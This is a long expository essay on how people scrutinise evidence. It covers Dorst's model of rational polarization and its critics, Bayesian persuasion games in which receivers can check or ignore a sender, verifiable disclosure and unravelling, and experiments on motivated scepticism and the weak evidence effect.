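In *Rational polarization and ambiguous evidence*, Dorst (2021) simulated 10,000 randomly generated searches for flaws in studies. The chance of finding a flaw if there was one accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in expected accuracy. He then simulated two groups of 20 people who started out 50 per cent confident in a claim. They chose 300 times between searching a study for the claim and searching one against it, each time picking the search they expected to do more for their accuracy. One group found between 60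 and 90 per cent of flaws in studies against the claim, but only between 10 and 40 per cent in studies for it. The other group had the opposite skills. The two groups' confidence in the claim gradually diverged.

A single search usually changes little. In one of Dorst's examples, a reader who is 25 per cent confident of a claim scrutinises a study that supports it, and her expected confidence falls only to 24.2 per cent. The simulated groups diverged because they searched so many times.

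The simulations' results also depend on their settings. Dorst reports that strange things happen when the chance of finding a flaw can be anywhere from 0 to 1, possibly because of an error in the code that he could not locate. When the difference in skill is very large, the groups move apart somewhat less. The program also uses each simulated person's own expectations to determine whether a study is flawed, so it shows what such people could predict about themselves, but not how they would fare if one side's studies really were worse.

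The theory fits some of the evidence on scrutiny. According to Dorst, people told to be accurate or unbiased still judge mixed evidence in their own favour, but they stop doing so when they are led to scrutinise both sides equally. This makes sense if people already think attacking the opposing study is the best way to find the truth. But people who were protecting their views without realising it might respond the same way. The theory also doesn't explain why Edwards and Smith's more emotional participants wrote down the same objection twice.

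Dorst also tries to explain why people sometimes avoid opposing arguments. He assumes that good arguments are easier to recognise than bad ones. Suppose a reader thinks an argument for some claim is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, she should become 90 per cent sure that it is, but if it is bad, she should become only 60 per cent sure of that. In an example from his simulations, her confidence in the claim rises from 50 to 74 per cent after a good argument and falls to 44 per cent after a bad one. The average is 59 per cent, so reading one side's arguments can shift her towards that side.

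If she expects the arguments to be too polished for her to find flaws, she will prefer the ones she thinks are more likely to be good, usually those on her own side. If she expects obvious flaws, she will prefer the opposing ones. This would explain both of Taber and Lodge's findings only if their students expected polished arguments when choosing what to read and flawed ones when rating them. That seems unlikely, since both tasks used arguments about the same two political issues.

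### From one search to hundreds

After one word puzzle, Haley's confidence rises from 50 to 58 per cent on average. To explain how people become sure of things they once doubted, Dorst has her repeat the exercise with many coins.

Suppose there are 100 puzzles. At first she thinks there is about a 46 per cent chance that more than half the coins landed heads. In a typical run, she finds a word in 25 puzzles, is 2/3 confident that each of another 25 has a solution, and is 1/3 confident that each of the remaining 50 does. Combining these beliefs, she expects about 58 heads and should be about 97 per cent sure that there were more than 50. Someone whose puzzles had solutions when the coins landed tails would be just as sure that more than half landed tails. Both could have predicted this before they started.

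But this can't pass Dorst's original test. Haley now thinks there is about a 50% chance that most of the coins will land heads, and she knows she will end up almost certain that they did. So she must expect her later self to be badly overconfident, and she wouldn't let her later self bet for her. Dorst proves that if every step in a series passes the test, the whole series does too, so at least one step here must fail.

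He responds by weakening the test. Nobody fully meets the original version, because anyone who might forget something can't trust her later self with every decision. But forgetting last Tuesday's lunch seems harmless, so he asks only that each change improve a person's expected accuracy about the questions she should care about. For Haley, those questions are whether she found each word and how each coin landed.

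After each puzzle, Haley forgets the letters but remembers how confident she was. While she could see the letters, she wondered whether her confidence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Once they are gone, her earlier opinion is the best guide she has, so she keeps it and no longer doubts it. She can then start the next puzzle without carrying over the ambiguity of the last one. Dorst proves that, with enough puzzles, she can be as sure as she likes beforehand that she will become almost certain that most of the coins landed heads, even though every step passes the weaker test.

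At each stage, she expects the next step to help her and the later ones to do harm. But when she reaches one of those later steps, she expects it to help too.

The result shows that looking only one step ahead can badly mislead a person, but it is a weaker defence of polarisation than it first appears. Dorst suspects that the drift would stop if people also had to expect greater accuracy about which opinions are rational. Salow had also deliberately excluded plans that rely on forgetting, and Haley can foresee her drift only because she will forget the details that would have let her question it later.

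### The dispute over Haley's hint

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects Dorst's argument even for a single search. It argues that Haley should have a prior over everything she might observe, including whether the letters strike her as word-like. Once she does, the supposed ambiguity disappears and her expected belief can't change.

Suppose that after a failed search the letters look word-like to her two-thirds of the time if there is a word and one-third of the time if there isn't. Her belief that there is a word should then be 1/2 if they look word-like and 1/5 if they don't. Including the cases in which she finds a word, her average belief is again 1/2. Her expected penalty is 0.15, compared with 0.08 in Dorst's model. Much of the extra accuracy in his model comes from assuming that, after a failed search, the rational belief is always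 higher when there is a word than when there isn't.

Dorst anticipates this critique and replies that it assumes something he denies, that if Haley can respond to a difference, she can tell for certain which side of it she is on. He thinks people can be sensitive to something without knowing it, much as someone can be humble without knowing that he is. This is plausible for many skills. But Haley can usually tell how a puzzle strikes her, even if she can't tell whether that impression is right, and the standard model requires only the impression.

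A reader commenting on the critique proposes a way to make money from Haley. Before the search, a trader buys two tickets from her. The first costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. The second pays a dollar if it landed tails, and she will hand it over after the search. The reader argues that if she expects to be 52 per cent confident of heads by then, the second ticket should cost 48 cents now. One ticket must pay out, so the trader would be sure to get a dollar for 98 cents.

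But before the search Haley thinks the coin is fair, so she has no reason to sell a tails ticket for less than 50 cents. The trader could instead wait until after the search and buy it at whatever price she then thinks is fair. With the numbers in Dorst's model, he would pay about 92 cents on average for the two tickets. He would not be sure of a profit, because whenever the coin landed tails, Haley would charge 67 cents for the tails ticket and he would pay $1.17 in all. Dorst's claim that nobody can guarantee her a loss therefore still holds. But she would lose about 8 cents on average by trading at her later prices, so she shouldn't promise to do so.

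She could also correct her later opinions by deciding in advance to subtract 1/9 from her confidence after every failed search. She could do this without knowing whether there was a word, because the rule depends only on her not finding one. Her confidence would then be 5/9 when she misses a word and 2/9 when there is none. Her average belief would return to 1/2, and her expected penalty would fall from 0.083 to 0.074.

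Dorst rules out this kind of correction by assuming that Haley can only keep her prior, adopt some other fixed opinion, or update as the model describes. He also argues that, after the search, she would expect any reduction in her confidence to make her less accurate. But before it, she can tell that a small reduction would help, and it is hard to see why a rational person couldn't remember to apply it.

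According to the critique, people can't keep consistent beliefs about everything they might observe, so their opinions will often shift predictably. By its standard, this would still be a failure of rationality, though an understandable one. Dorst could therefore be right about how one-sided searching changes people's minds, even if people ought to correct for the effect. Kelly's advice to be less confident after a one-sided search is a correction of this kind, but readers can't work out how large it should be unless they know how often they miss flaws.

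## A persuader whose audience can check

The readers Dorst describes look for flaws in studies that nobody designed to persuade them. Prosecutors, advertisers and lobbyists choose their evidence to persuade an audience, which gives the audience another reason to check it.

Economists study this with Bayesian persuasion, a game in which a sender commits in advance to a test whose result the receiver will see. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

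The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The law then requires him to report the full result. His problem would be different if he could hide an unfavourable result.

If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. He does best with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 such defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones test positive. After a positive result, the judge therefore believes the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60.

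The judge knows that the prosecutor chose the test to maximise convictions and that half the people she convicts are innocent, but she still can't do better by ignoring the result.

The martingale property explains why the prosecutor can't get more than 60. The judge's possible beliefs must average 0.3, and she convicts only at 0.5 or above, so the chance of conviction can't exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. To reach this limit, he must leave her certain of innocence whenever she acquits and only just willing to convict whenever she convicts.

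As a result, the test is worth nothing to her. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. She is also right in 70 cases with the test, because she is right about the 40 people she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts. By Good's theorem, free information can't make her worse off, but the prosecutor has kept this test from helping her.

Persuasion of this kind helps the sender only if the receiver would not otherwise do what the sender wants. If the judge had started with a 0.7 probability of guilt, she would have convicted anyway, and the prosecutor would have had no reason to investigate.

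### When the judge can check

Analyses like this one usually assume that the receiver does no fact-checking, as *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) points out. A real judge might order her own inquiry. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, let receivers do this. After seeing the sender's result, receivers can pay for verification, which in this model always reveals the truth. The cost varies between receivers, and the sender doesn't know any receiver's cost.

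If both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad, the gain from checking at belief μ is min(μ, 1 − μ), the chance that the judge would otherwise get the verdict wrong. If judges' checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who check equals this gain.

| Belief in guilt after the result | Verdict without checking | Share of judges who check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acquit | 0% |
| 0.2 | Acquit | 20% |
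| 0.5 | Convict | 50% |
| 0.7 | Convict | 30% |
| 0.95 | Convict | 5% |

Judges check most often when the sender has only just convinced them to convict. After a positive result from the prosecutor's test, a judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, which is where checking is most common. If convicting an innocent person were nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, judges would convict only when that probability was at least 0.9, and checking would be most common at 0.9 instead.

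Judges now check 30 of the 60 positive results and find that 15 of those defendants are innocent, so convictions fall from 60 to 45. The prosecutor could use a stricter test so that fewer judges would check, but then fewer defendants would test positive. If a positive result raised the judge's probability of guilt to 0.6, only 50 defendants would test positive and 42 would be convicted. When his test is free, the prosecutor gets the most convictions by keeping the original one.

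The original test stops being the prosecutor's best choice once the highest checking cost falls below 0.75. If costs run only from 0 to 0.5, every judge would check a positive result from that test, and only the 30 guilty defendants would be convicted. The prosecutor would get about 35 convictions from a test whose positive result raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.71.

The chance to check also makes the prosecutor's test useful to the judge. With costs between 0 and 1, her expected payoff is 0.775 after paying for any checks, compared with 0.745 if she could check but had no test. The test helps because it clears 40 of the defendants, whose cases she doesn't need to pay to check.

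### A sender who leaves nothing to check

Matysková and Montes (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, reach a different result. Their receiver can gather as much or as little extra information as she likes, at a cost that rises with the amount of uncertainty it removes. They show that the sender can do best by providing enough information that the receiver doesn't want any more.

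Suppose the judge would respond to a positive result by learning something further. The prosecutor can build whatever she would have learned into his own test without changing any verdicts or making himself worse off. She then has no reason to look for more, because if more had been worth learning, her own investigation would have included it.

Matysková (2018) had worked through a simple case in an early version of the paper, with a seller who lets a buyer listen to a song before she decides whether to buy the CD. Her formula also applies to the judge. If removing one bit of uncertainty costs *b*, where a right verdict is worth 1, the judge will convict without looking further only if her belief is at least

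2<sup>1/*b*</sup> ÷ (1 + 2<sup>1/*b*</sup>).

The chance of a conviction is then 0.3 divided by this number.

| Cost of removing one bit | Belief the test must produce | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to consider | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 51 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 38 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 32 | 98 |

The judge never buys information at any of these prices. The prosecutor gives her better information only because she could get it elsewhere, and he wins fewer convictions as that information gets cheaper. An observer would see no checks and might wrongly conclude that the judge was taking the prosecutor's word for everything.

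When checking has a cost of 1, Matysková and Montes's judge convicts in 45 of every 100 cases and reaches the right verdict in 85, without incurring any checking cost. Lukyanov and Safaryan's judges, whose checking costs lie between 0 and 1, reach the same totals, but they check 30 of every 100 cases and incur an average cost of 0.075 per case.

Making information easier to get can't hurt a receiver in this model if she has only two options and there are only two possible truths, but it can if she has more options. In a working paper of the same title, Matysková and Montes (2021) give an example in which the sender and receiver agree on which direction to move but the receiver tends to overreact. The sender keeps his information vague to stop her from going too far. When it becomes easier for her to find out more, he has to be vaguer still, or she would learn the little extra that would push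 her to an extreme. She ends up looking for nothing herself and knowing less than she would if information were harder to get.

### When cheaper checking means less disclosure

Lukyanov and Safaryan find that receivers can lose even when there are only two options and two possible truths. In their full model, the sender pays for his test in proportion to how much it moves receivers' beliefs, measured by the variance of those beliefs.

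A sender who has to pay for a test may prefer to leave some of the checking to his audience. A check hurts the prosecutor when it clears a defendant the judge was about to convict, but helps him when it shows that a defendant the judge was about to acquit is guilty. With no test and checking costs between 0 and 1, judges would check 30 cases in 100 and convict 9 people.

Suppose the test from the original example costs the prosecutor 0.144, where a conviction is worth 1. The table shows what happens when the highest checking cost falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

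| | Highest checking cost 0.71 | Highest checking cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's test | Original test | None |
| Cases that judges check | 42% | 60% |
| Cases in which the judge ends up certain | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong verdicts | 9% | 12% |
| Average spent on checking | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| Convictions | 39% | 18% |
| Prosecutor's payoff | 0.246 | 0.180 |

When checking is this cheap, every judge checks a positive result from the original test. The test would then produce 30 convictions per 100 cases and leave the prosecutor with 0.156 after its cost. He does better to skip the test and rely on judges who find out for themselves that a defendant is guilty. Judges check more often than before, but this doesn't make up for losing a test that used to clear 40 innocent defendants. Everyone, including the prosecutor, ends up worse off.

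This can happen for any prior below one half, depending on how hard checking is for the judges. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that it can also happen when the judges' standards of proof differ slightly. Easier checking can then leave judges at every standard worse informed, averaging over how hard they find it to check.

In other cases, the sender gains when checking costs less. If the original test would cost 0.6, the prosecutor runs a much weaker one instead. When the highest checking cost falls from 1 to 0.5, he stops testing altogether, and convictions rise slightly, from 17 to 18 per cent. Since he no longer pays for a test, his payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The judges gain too, because the test they lose gave them very little information.

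Two assumptions separate these results from Matysková and Montes's. Cheaper checking can reduce disclosure here only because the sender faces a cost. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's basic model, where all judges have the same standard of proof, cheaper checking never makes a free test less informative, and it always hurts the sender.

The other assumption, about the checks themselves, explains why judges check at all. Matysková and Montes's sender knows exactly what his receiver would learn by checking, so he can provide it himself. Lukyanov and Safaryan's sender has to give the same test to judges who differ in how hard they find checking, including some who find it almost effortless. He could stop all of them from checking only by revealing the whole truth, but then he would lose the convictions he gets from judges who find checking too hard.

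The make-up of the audience also matters. If judges' standards of proof were spread evenly from 0 to 1, checks would produce exactly as many convictions as they overturned. A prosecutor would then never run a test that cost anything, whatever the cost of checking.

Receivers may also share what they find. Suppose each of two judges would check 80 per cent of the time on her own. If they must decide simultaneously whether to check, but each always hears what the other finds, each will check only 44 per cent of the time. The chance that a judge learns the truth falls from 80 to 69 per cent. Both are still better off on average, because they do so much less checking.

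### A check that can fail

In Yang (2024), *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, receivers do check, as in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model. As in Matysková and Montes's model, though, the sender discloses for free and never gains when checking gets cheaper.

Yang's example is an online shop that earns a commission on every sale. A product costs 0.6, and its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If customers can't check, the shop should recommend every product with quality above 0.2. The recommended products have an average quality of exactly 0.6, so customers are just willing to buy them, and the shop makes a sale 80 per cent of the time.

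Now suppose a customer can pay 0.01 for a check that reveals the quality 90 per cent of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The shop then does best to divide products into three groups.

| Quality | What the shop does | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Doesn't recommend it | Doesn't buy |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | Recommends buying at once | Buys without checking |
| 0.34 to 0.50, or above 0.92 | Recommends it without further assurance | Checks, and buys unless the quality turns out to be below 0.6 |

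The shop puts the best products in the same group as the mediocre ones so that the group's average quality is 0.6, which is high enough for customers whose check fails to buy from it. The shop therefore sells some mediocre products that it could not have sold otherwise. Its sales fall to 51.6 per cent, and customers, who gained nothing on average before, now gain on average.

The shop can't prevent these checks by doing the checking itself. If it revealed the quality 90 per cent of the time, customers who still didn't know it could use their own check, and would want to. Matysková and Montes's argument doesn't work here because it requires a receiver who wants no more information once she has been given what she would have acquired herself.

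Yang also considers customers who learn the quality 90 per cent of the time without choosing to check. The shop should then go back to recommending everything above 0.2. Its recommendations can't influence customers who know the quality, so it designs them for the rest. The shop discloses more when customers choose whether to check, because a more informative recommendation can persuade them not to.

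According to Lukyanov and Safaryan, the published version shows that when quality is evenly spread, cheaper or more reliable checks never make a customer less likely to decide correctly. In the prosecutor's case, wrong verdicts rose from 9 to 12 per cent when checking got cheaper, because the prosecutor, who had to pay for his test, gave it up.

### Paying attention before reading

These receivers all see the sender's message for free and pay only if they want to know more. But reading a message also takes time, and people often have to decide whether to read it before they know what is in it.

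Suppose reading the prosecutor's report lowers the judge's payoff by 0.05. The original test is worth nothing to her, so she would leave the report unread and acquit everyone. To get her to read it, the prosecutor has to make it worth 0.05 to her. He can do this by clearing five more innocent people out of every 100 defendants, which leaves him with 55 convictions.

People can have a reason to ignore a persuader even when they don't dislike his message. Someone who expects him to tell her only just enough to change her mind gains nothing by listening. He can overcome this by disclosing more, but if he doesn't know how much each person values her time, some people will still ignore him.

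Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies this more general case. Readers differ in what they would do without the message and in how hard they find attention, and the sender knows neither. Readers choose how much effort to make, which determines their chance of taking in the message. Those who miss it act on their priors. Among readers who find attention equally hard, those who were closest to undecided beforehand make an effort.

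If readers' alternatives cluster around a single value, the sender does best to reveal the exact quality of poor products and group all the good ones together. Yang's shop, for example, wants customers to think well of its products but doesn't reveal which ones are excellent, because the other recommended products would then look worse and customers would stop buying them.

The sender still has this motive when attention is costly, but his cutoff changes. If reading the shop's recommendation costs a customer 0.02, the shop has to raise its cutoff from 0.2 to about 0.25 to get anyone to read the recommendation. Dall'Ara proves that a small attention cost generally leads the sender to disclose more than he would if attention were free.

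In Bloedel and Segal (2019), *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, the reader also decides how closely to read, and absorbing more of the message requires more effort. Their example is an employee deciding whether to give the boss all the details or just a summary. If the two want the same thing, a simple message can be better, because it directs the boss's attention to what matters and leads to fewer mistakes. A seller whose interests conflict with the buyer's may prefer a detailed message, because a buyer who skims it will make mistakes, some of which lead to sales.

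This is consistent with the advice to withhold detail, because the detail concerns different products. Dall'Ara notes that the seller in Bloedel and Segal's later work also groups the favourable cases together. The seller gives detail about the unfavourable ones, and a buyer who skims it may mistake a product that is slightly too poor for one that is good enough.

### What scrutiny follows

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge starts out thinking the defendant is probably innocent. When she can check results, she checks half of those that point to guilt and none of those that point to innocence. She doesn't care which verdict is right, but in an experiment her behaviour would look like a clear case of selective scrutiny. She would behave the same way if she hoped for a conviction, as long as she still aimed only to get the verdict right.

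The judge checks a result because she is undecided and a mistake would matter. If a wrong verdict were twice as bad, all judges would check a positive result, instead of only half of them. A result that leaves no doubt isn't worth checking, however unwelcome it is.

Persuaders are part of the reason people scrutinise evidence against their views. A persuader has a reason to design a test only for people who would otherwise decide against him, and he does best by convincing them just enough to decide in his favour. For people who face such persuaders, the messages most worth checking are therefore often those that oppose their views.

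This explanation predicts that people are less likely to check evidence that leaves them more certain, which could distinguish it from dislike of the evidence. With checking costs between 0 and 1, a judge who starts at 0.3 has a 50 per cent chance of checking evidence that takes her to 0.5, but only a 5 per cent chance of checking evidence that takes her to 0.95. She is more likely to check a weak result in favour of innocence that leaves her at 0.2 than the evidence that takes her to 0.95. If people scrutinise evidence because they dislike its conclusion, it is hard to see why they would scrutinise the strongest evidence against their views less.

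Selective scrutiny also requires the receiver to see the result before she decides whether to check. In Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification*, the receiver knows which test the sender has chosen but must commit to a probability of checking before the result arrives. She therefore checks welcome and unwelcome results equally often. The possibility of a check still influences the sender. She checks less when she expects to make fewer mistakes, so he discloses at least as much as he would if she could not check.

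These models fit courts and advertising better than they fit Edwards and Smith's experiment, where nobody had designed the arguments to leave the students undecided and the students had no verdict to reach. They also assume that receivers correctly judge how strong a result is as evidence. In *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design*, Zhou tested a related game in which the sender isn't fully bound by the plan he announces. The theory predicts that easier verification helps a lot when the sender is only loosely bound and much less when he is tightly bound. The experiment supported this, but receivers responded less strongly than predicted. Zhou's results are consistent with people giving too little weight to the prior and changing their beliefs too little in response to new evidence.

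## Reading messages from someone who may hide bad news

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to report whatever his tests found, but most persuaders can withhold unfavourable results. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which the sender cannot lie but may stay silent or be vague, so the receiver has to judge the message partly by what it leaves out. A restaurant owner, for example, can keep her hygiene certificate in a drawer but can't display a false one.

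### Why silence can mean the worst

Suppose inspectors give every restaurant in a town a hygiene score of 1, 2 or 3, and each score is equally common. Owners can show their certificates for free, and customers pay more the higher they think the score is.

If no owner showed a certificate, customers would expect a score of 2 everywhere, so an owner with a 3 would gain by showing hers. Once owners with a 3 do so, an empty window means a 1 or a 2, and customers expect 1.5. An owner with a 2 then gains by showing hers too. Only owners with a 1 still have empty windows, so customers should read an empty window as a 1.

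Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the result unravelling. It also applies to vague messages. A sign promising "at least a 2" means a 2, because an owner with a 3 would have said so. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) gives the example of a student described as "in the top ten". A rational reader should conclude that the student came tenth. The paper calls a belief sceptical if, among the possibilities the message leaves open, it puts all the probability on the one the sender would least like the receiver to believe.

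This kind of distrust depends on what the sender wants, whereas the reader in an earlier section lost trust in an unknown institute only because it disagreed with her.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Unravelling can stop early for several reasons. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two: the cost of disclosure and doubt about whether the sender knows anything. If showing a certificate cost an owner 0.6 of a point, owners with a 2 would be left with 1.4. They would do better to stay silent along with the owners who have a 1, because customers would then expect 1.5 from silent owners.

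Doubt about what the sender knows matters more for arguments. Suppose inspectors haven't reached some restaurants, and these are no better or worse than the rest. Owners with a 2 or a 3 still show their certificates, but an owner with an empty window may now have no certificate.

| Share of restaurants not inspected | Chance that an empty window hides a 1 | Score customers should expect |
|---|---|---|
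| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.75 |

When an owner shows no certificate, customers should be more suspicious the more likely they think she is to have one. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) extends this to senders who may hold many kinds of evidence, such as DNA, witnesses and documents, and can show any part of it.

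The difficulty is to define what it means to expect "more evidence" when there are so many combinations. Rappoport's definition compares pairs of senders. Suppose a sender of type *t* could pass for one of type *t*′ by leaving something out. A receiver with belief *f* expects more evidence than one with belief *g* if, for every such pair,

*f*(*t*) × *g*(*t*′) ≥ *f*(*t*′) × *g*(*t*).

In other words, she gives at least as high odds as the other receiver does that a sender who looks like *t*′ is really a *t* who has left something out. Rappoport proves that she will then treat every sender no better than the other receiver would, whatever decision she faces. The converse also holds if both receivers consider the same types possible. The result applies to the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, since disclosure games can have several.

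Someone who expects a sender to have more evidence on average isn't always more suspicious that the sender is hiding some. Suppose one juror thinks a prosecutor has zero, one or two pieces of evidence with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while another thinks the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The second juror expects more evidence on average. But if the prosecutor shows one piece, the second juror thinks he is equally likely to have one or two, while the first thinks he is twice as likely to have two as one. The first juror therefore has more reason to suspect that he is hiding something.

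Rappoport uses the theorem to explain what lawyers call the CSI effect, after the television series. A 2009 study found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. They may expect a prosecutor with a good case to have more evidence. The theorem also implies that people respond more favourably to a sender when they think he is more likely to be someone who always reveals everything.

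Even good evidence can be useless to someone who may be hiding bad news. In one of Rappoport's examples, a witness saw the defendant commit a crime at about 8 o'clock, and there may be a second witness who saw him commit it at about 11. The first witness alone would strengthen the case, but the two together would get it thrown out. A juror who hears only from the first has to wonder whether the prosecutor is hiding the second, so a prosecutor who has only the first does no better than one who has no witness.

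### A test with flattering and unflattering news

In experiments, receivers are often too trusting when a sender stays silent. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes this as the usual finding when the sender has one fact to reveal or hide, and reports an experiment that added a second fact. Senders with two facts revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed only one, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

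Hagenbach and Saucet tested whether people are also less sceptical when scepticism would hurt. In online sessions, 464 people, mostly students at the Technical University of Berlin, each played ten games as either a sender or a receiver. In each game, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a range of consecutive numbers that had to include it. The receiver guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was. Nobody learned the result of a game before playing the next.

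All the participants had first taken a 15-minute intelligence test. For some receivers, the number was the rank of their score against those of four other people, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For others, it was a meaningless rank among random numbers. Receivers knew that senders never learned what the number stood for, so they had no reason to think a sender was sparing their feelings.

The researchers also varied the senders' incentives. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed a low number. If such a sender says "1, 2 or 3", the sceptical reading is 3, because a sender who had seen a 1 or a 2 could have ruled out the 3. For a receiver whose own intelligence is being ranked, 3 is the least welcome of these possibilities. Other senders earned more when the receiver guessed a high number. If one of them says "3, 4 or 5", the sceptical reading is again 3, but here 3 is the best of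 the possible ranks.

The table shows how sceptical receivers were on average in the 1,605 games where they got a vague message and guessed a number within its range. A score of 1 means they guessed the sceptical number, and 0 means the number at the opposite end of the range.

| | Meaningless number | Own intelligence rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reading is the best rank in the message | 0.64 | 0.69 |
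| Sceptical reading is the worst rank in the message | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Receivers were clearly less sceptical when scepticism threatened their self-image. On average, they scored no better than 0.5, the score of someone who ignored the sender's aims and always guessed the middle of the range. They were least sceptical when the sceptical reading was a rank of 4 or 5, but those messages were also vaguer on average and so harder to work out.

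Receivers' prior beliefs could explain some of this difference, even if they had no wish to feel clever. Senders who wanted a low guess followed the expected strategy about 71 per cent of the time, naming every number up to the true one. A receiver who was sure she had done well on the test might reasonably suspect that the message she received was one of the exceptions. In an earlier version of the paper, Hagenbach and Saucet report that people with a higher opinion of their performance were less sceptical when scepticism threatened that opinion, and more sceptical when it flattered them. But when they excluded the most confident people, the remaining receivers were still less sceptical about a low intelligence rank than about a meaningless one, so priors don't seem to explain the whole difference.

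### Half of the usual picture

Motivated scepticism usually means doubting what one doesn't want to hear, as when students in Ditto and Lopez's study doubted a saliva test that gave them bad news. In Hagenbach and Saucet's game, doubting the sender meant concluding that the news was bad, and people doubted less. Both results make sense if people use doubt to protect their opinion of themselves.

But if that were the whole explanation, people should also doubt more when doubting lets them think better of themselves, and the experiment found no clear sign of this. The rise from 0.64 to 0.69 could easily be due to chance. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the fall in the other condition, so the experiment may have missed a real effect.

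Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that people in the neutral game had already reached the limit of their ability to reason about the sender. This is plausible, because people who did better on the intelligence test were more sceptical, with an average scepticism score of 0.62 compared with 0.54 for the rest. People can fail to finish an argument they are able to follow because they don't want to believe its conclusion, but wanting to believe the conclusion doesn't help them follow an argument that is too hard for them.

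In the version published in 2025, Hagenbach and Saucet propose two models of what receivers might be doing. In one, the receiver works out the sceptical reading and then adjusts her belief to suit herself. On a scale where higher is better, she chooses the belief *b* that maximises

−(*b* − *s*)² + α*b*,

where *s* is the sceptical reading and α is how much she cares about her self-image. The solution is *s* + α/2, or the best possibility in the message if that is lower. With an α of 2, a receiver who works out that she came third would settle on second. If third is already the best rank in the message, she has nothing to gain by adjusting her belief. The model therefore explains why flattery made no difference, but it also implies that people with no stake are fully sceptical, and they were not.

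In the other model, the receiver reasons in steps, and what she wants to believe affects how many steps she takes. If a sender who wants a low guess says "1, 2 or 3", the receiver can first rule out 1, because a sender who saw a 1 would have said so. She can then rule out 2, because a sender who saw a 2 would have ruled out 3. Each step brings her closer to bad news, so she has a reason to stop early. When each step brings better news, she continues for as long as she can follow the argument.

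The guesses fit this account. When the sceptical reading was a high number, 54 per cent of receivers with a meaningless number made at least one guess that required ruling out three possibilities, compared with only 19 per cent of those guessing their intelligence rank. When the sceptical reading was a low number, 44 per cent of those with a meaningless number and 50 per cent of those guessing their rank did so. But Hagenbach and Saucet inferred the reasoning steps from the guesses, so they could not distinguish someone who stopped early from someone who worked out the whole argument and then adjusted her answer.

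A receiver who stops early is scrutinising selectively, because she examines a comfortable message too little. If she instead adjusts her answer, she has examined the message properly and then ignored the result.

### Weak arguments that backfire

People sometimes draw strong conclusions from what a persuader leaves out. Psychologists have found that a weak argument for a claim can make people believe the claim less, and they call this the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may become more confident that the defendant is innocent.

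Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that the effect is a sensible response to someone who would have shown stronger evidence if they had it. They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge decides whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One wants the judge to say "longer" and the other wants "shorter".

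Suppose the first contestant shows a six-inch stick. If he picked it at random, and every whole number of inches is equally likely, there is about a 54 per cent chance that the average is more than five inches. If he picked the longest stick he had, the chance is about 3 per cent.

The 723 participants first said which of five example sticks they expected each contestant to show. They then acted as the judge, saw one stick, and gave their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Two-thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a stick that only just favoured the contestant, their average belief in his side was 34.7, well below the neutral 50. The others averaged 50.1.

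An older explanation is that people compare an argument with a minimum standard of strength and count it against the claim if it falls short. This doesn't explain why the effect would depend on what people expect from the speaker. But Barnett and colleagues didn't assign those expectations at random, and they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. First asking people to think like a contestant may also have encouraged them to reason about the contestants' motives.

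Even the suspicious participants changed their beliefs much less than they should have if they were certain that the contestant had shown his longest stick. They may have been unsure of his strategy, or, like many receivers in disclosure games, they may have inferred too little from what they didn't see.

Showing off good news can similarly backfire. *False Modesty* uses a disclosure game to explain why boasting can be a sign of weakness, and looks at how academics use titles such as "Dr" and "Professor". At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 academics used a title in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities.

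### Weighing a speaker's motives

A sceptical listener also has to judge how much the speaker cares about her. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* models a speaker who decides what to recommend by weighing

λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × his own gain,

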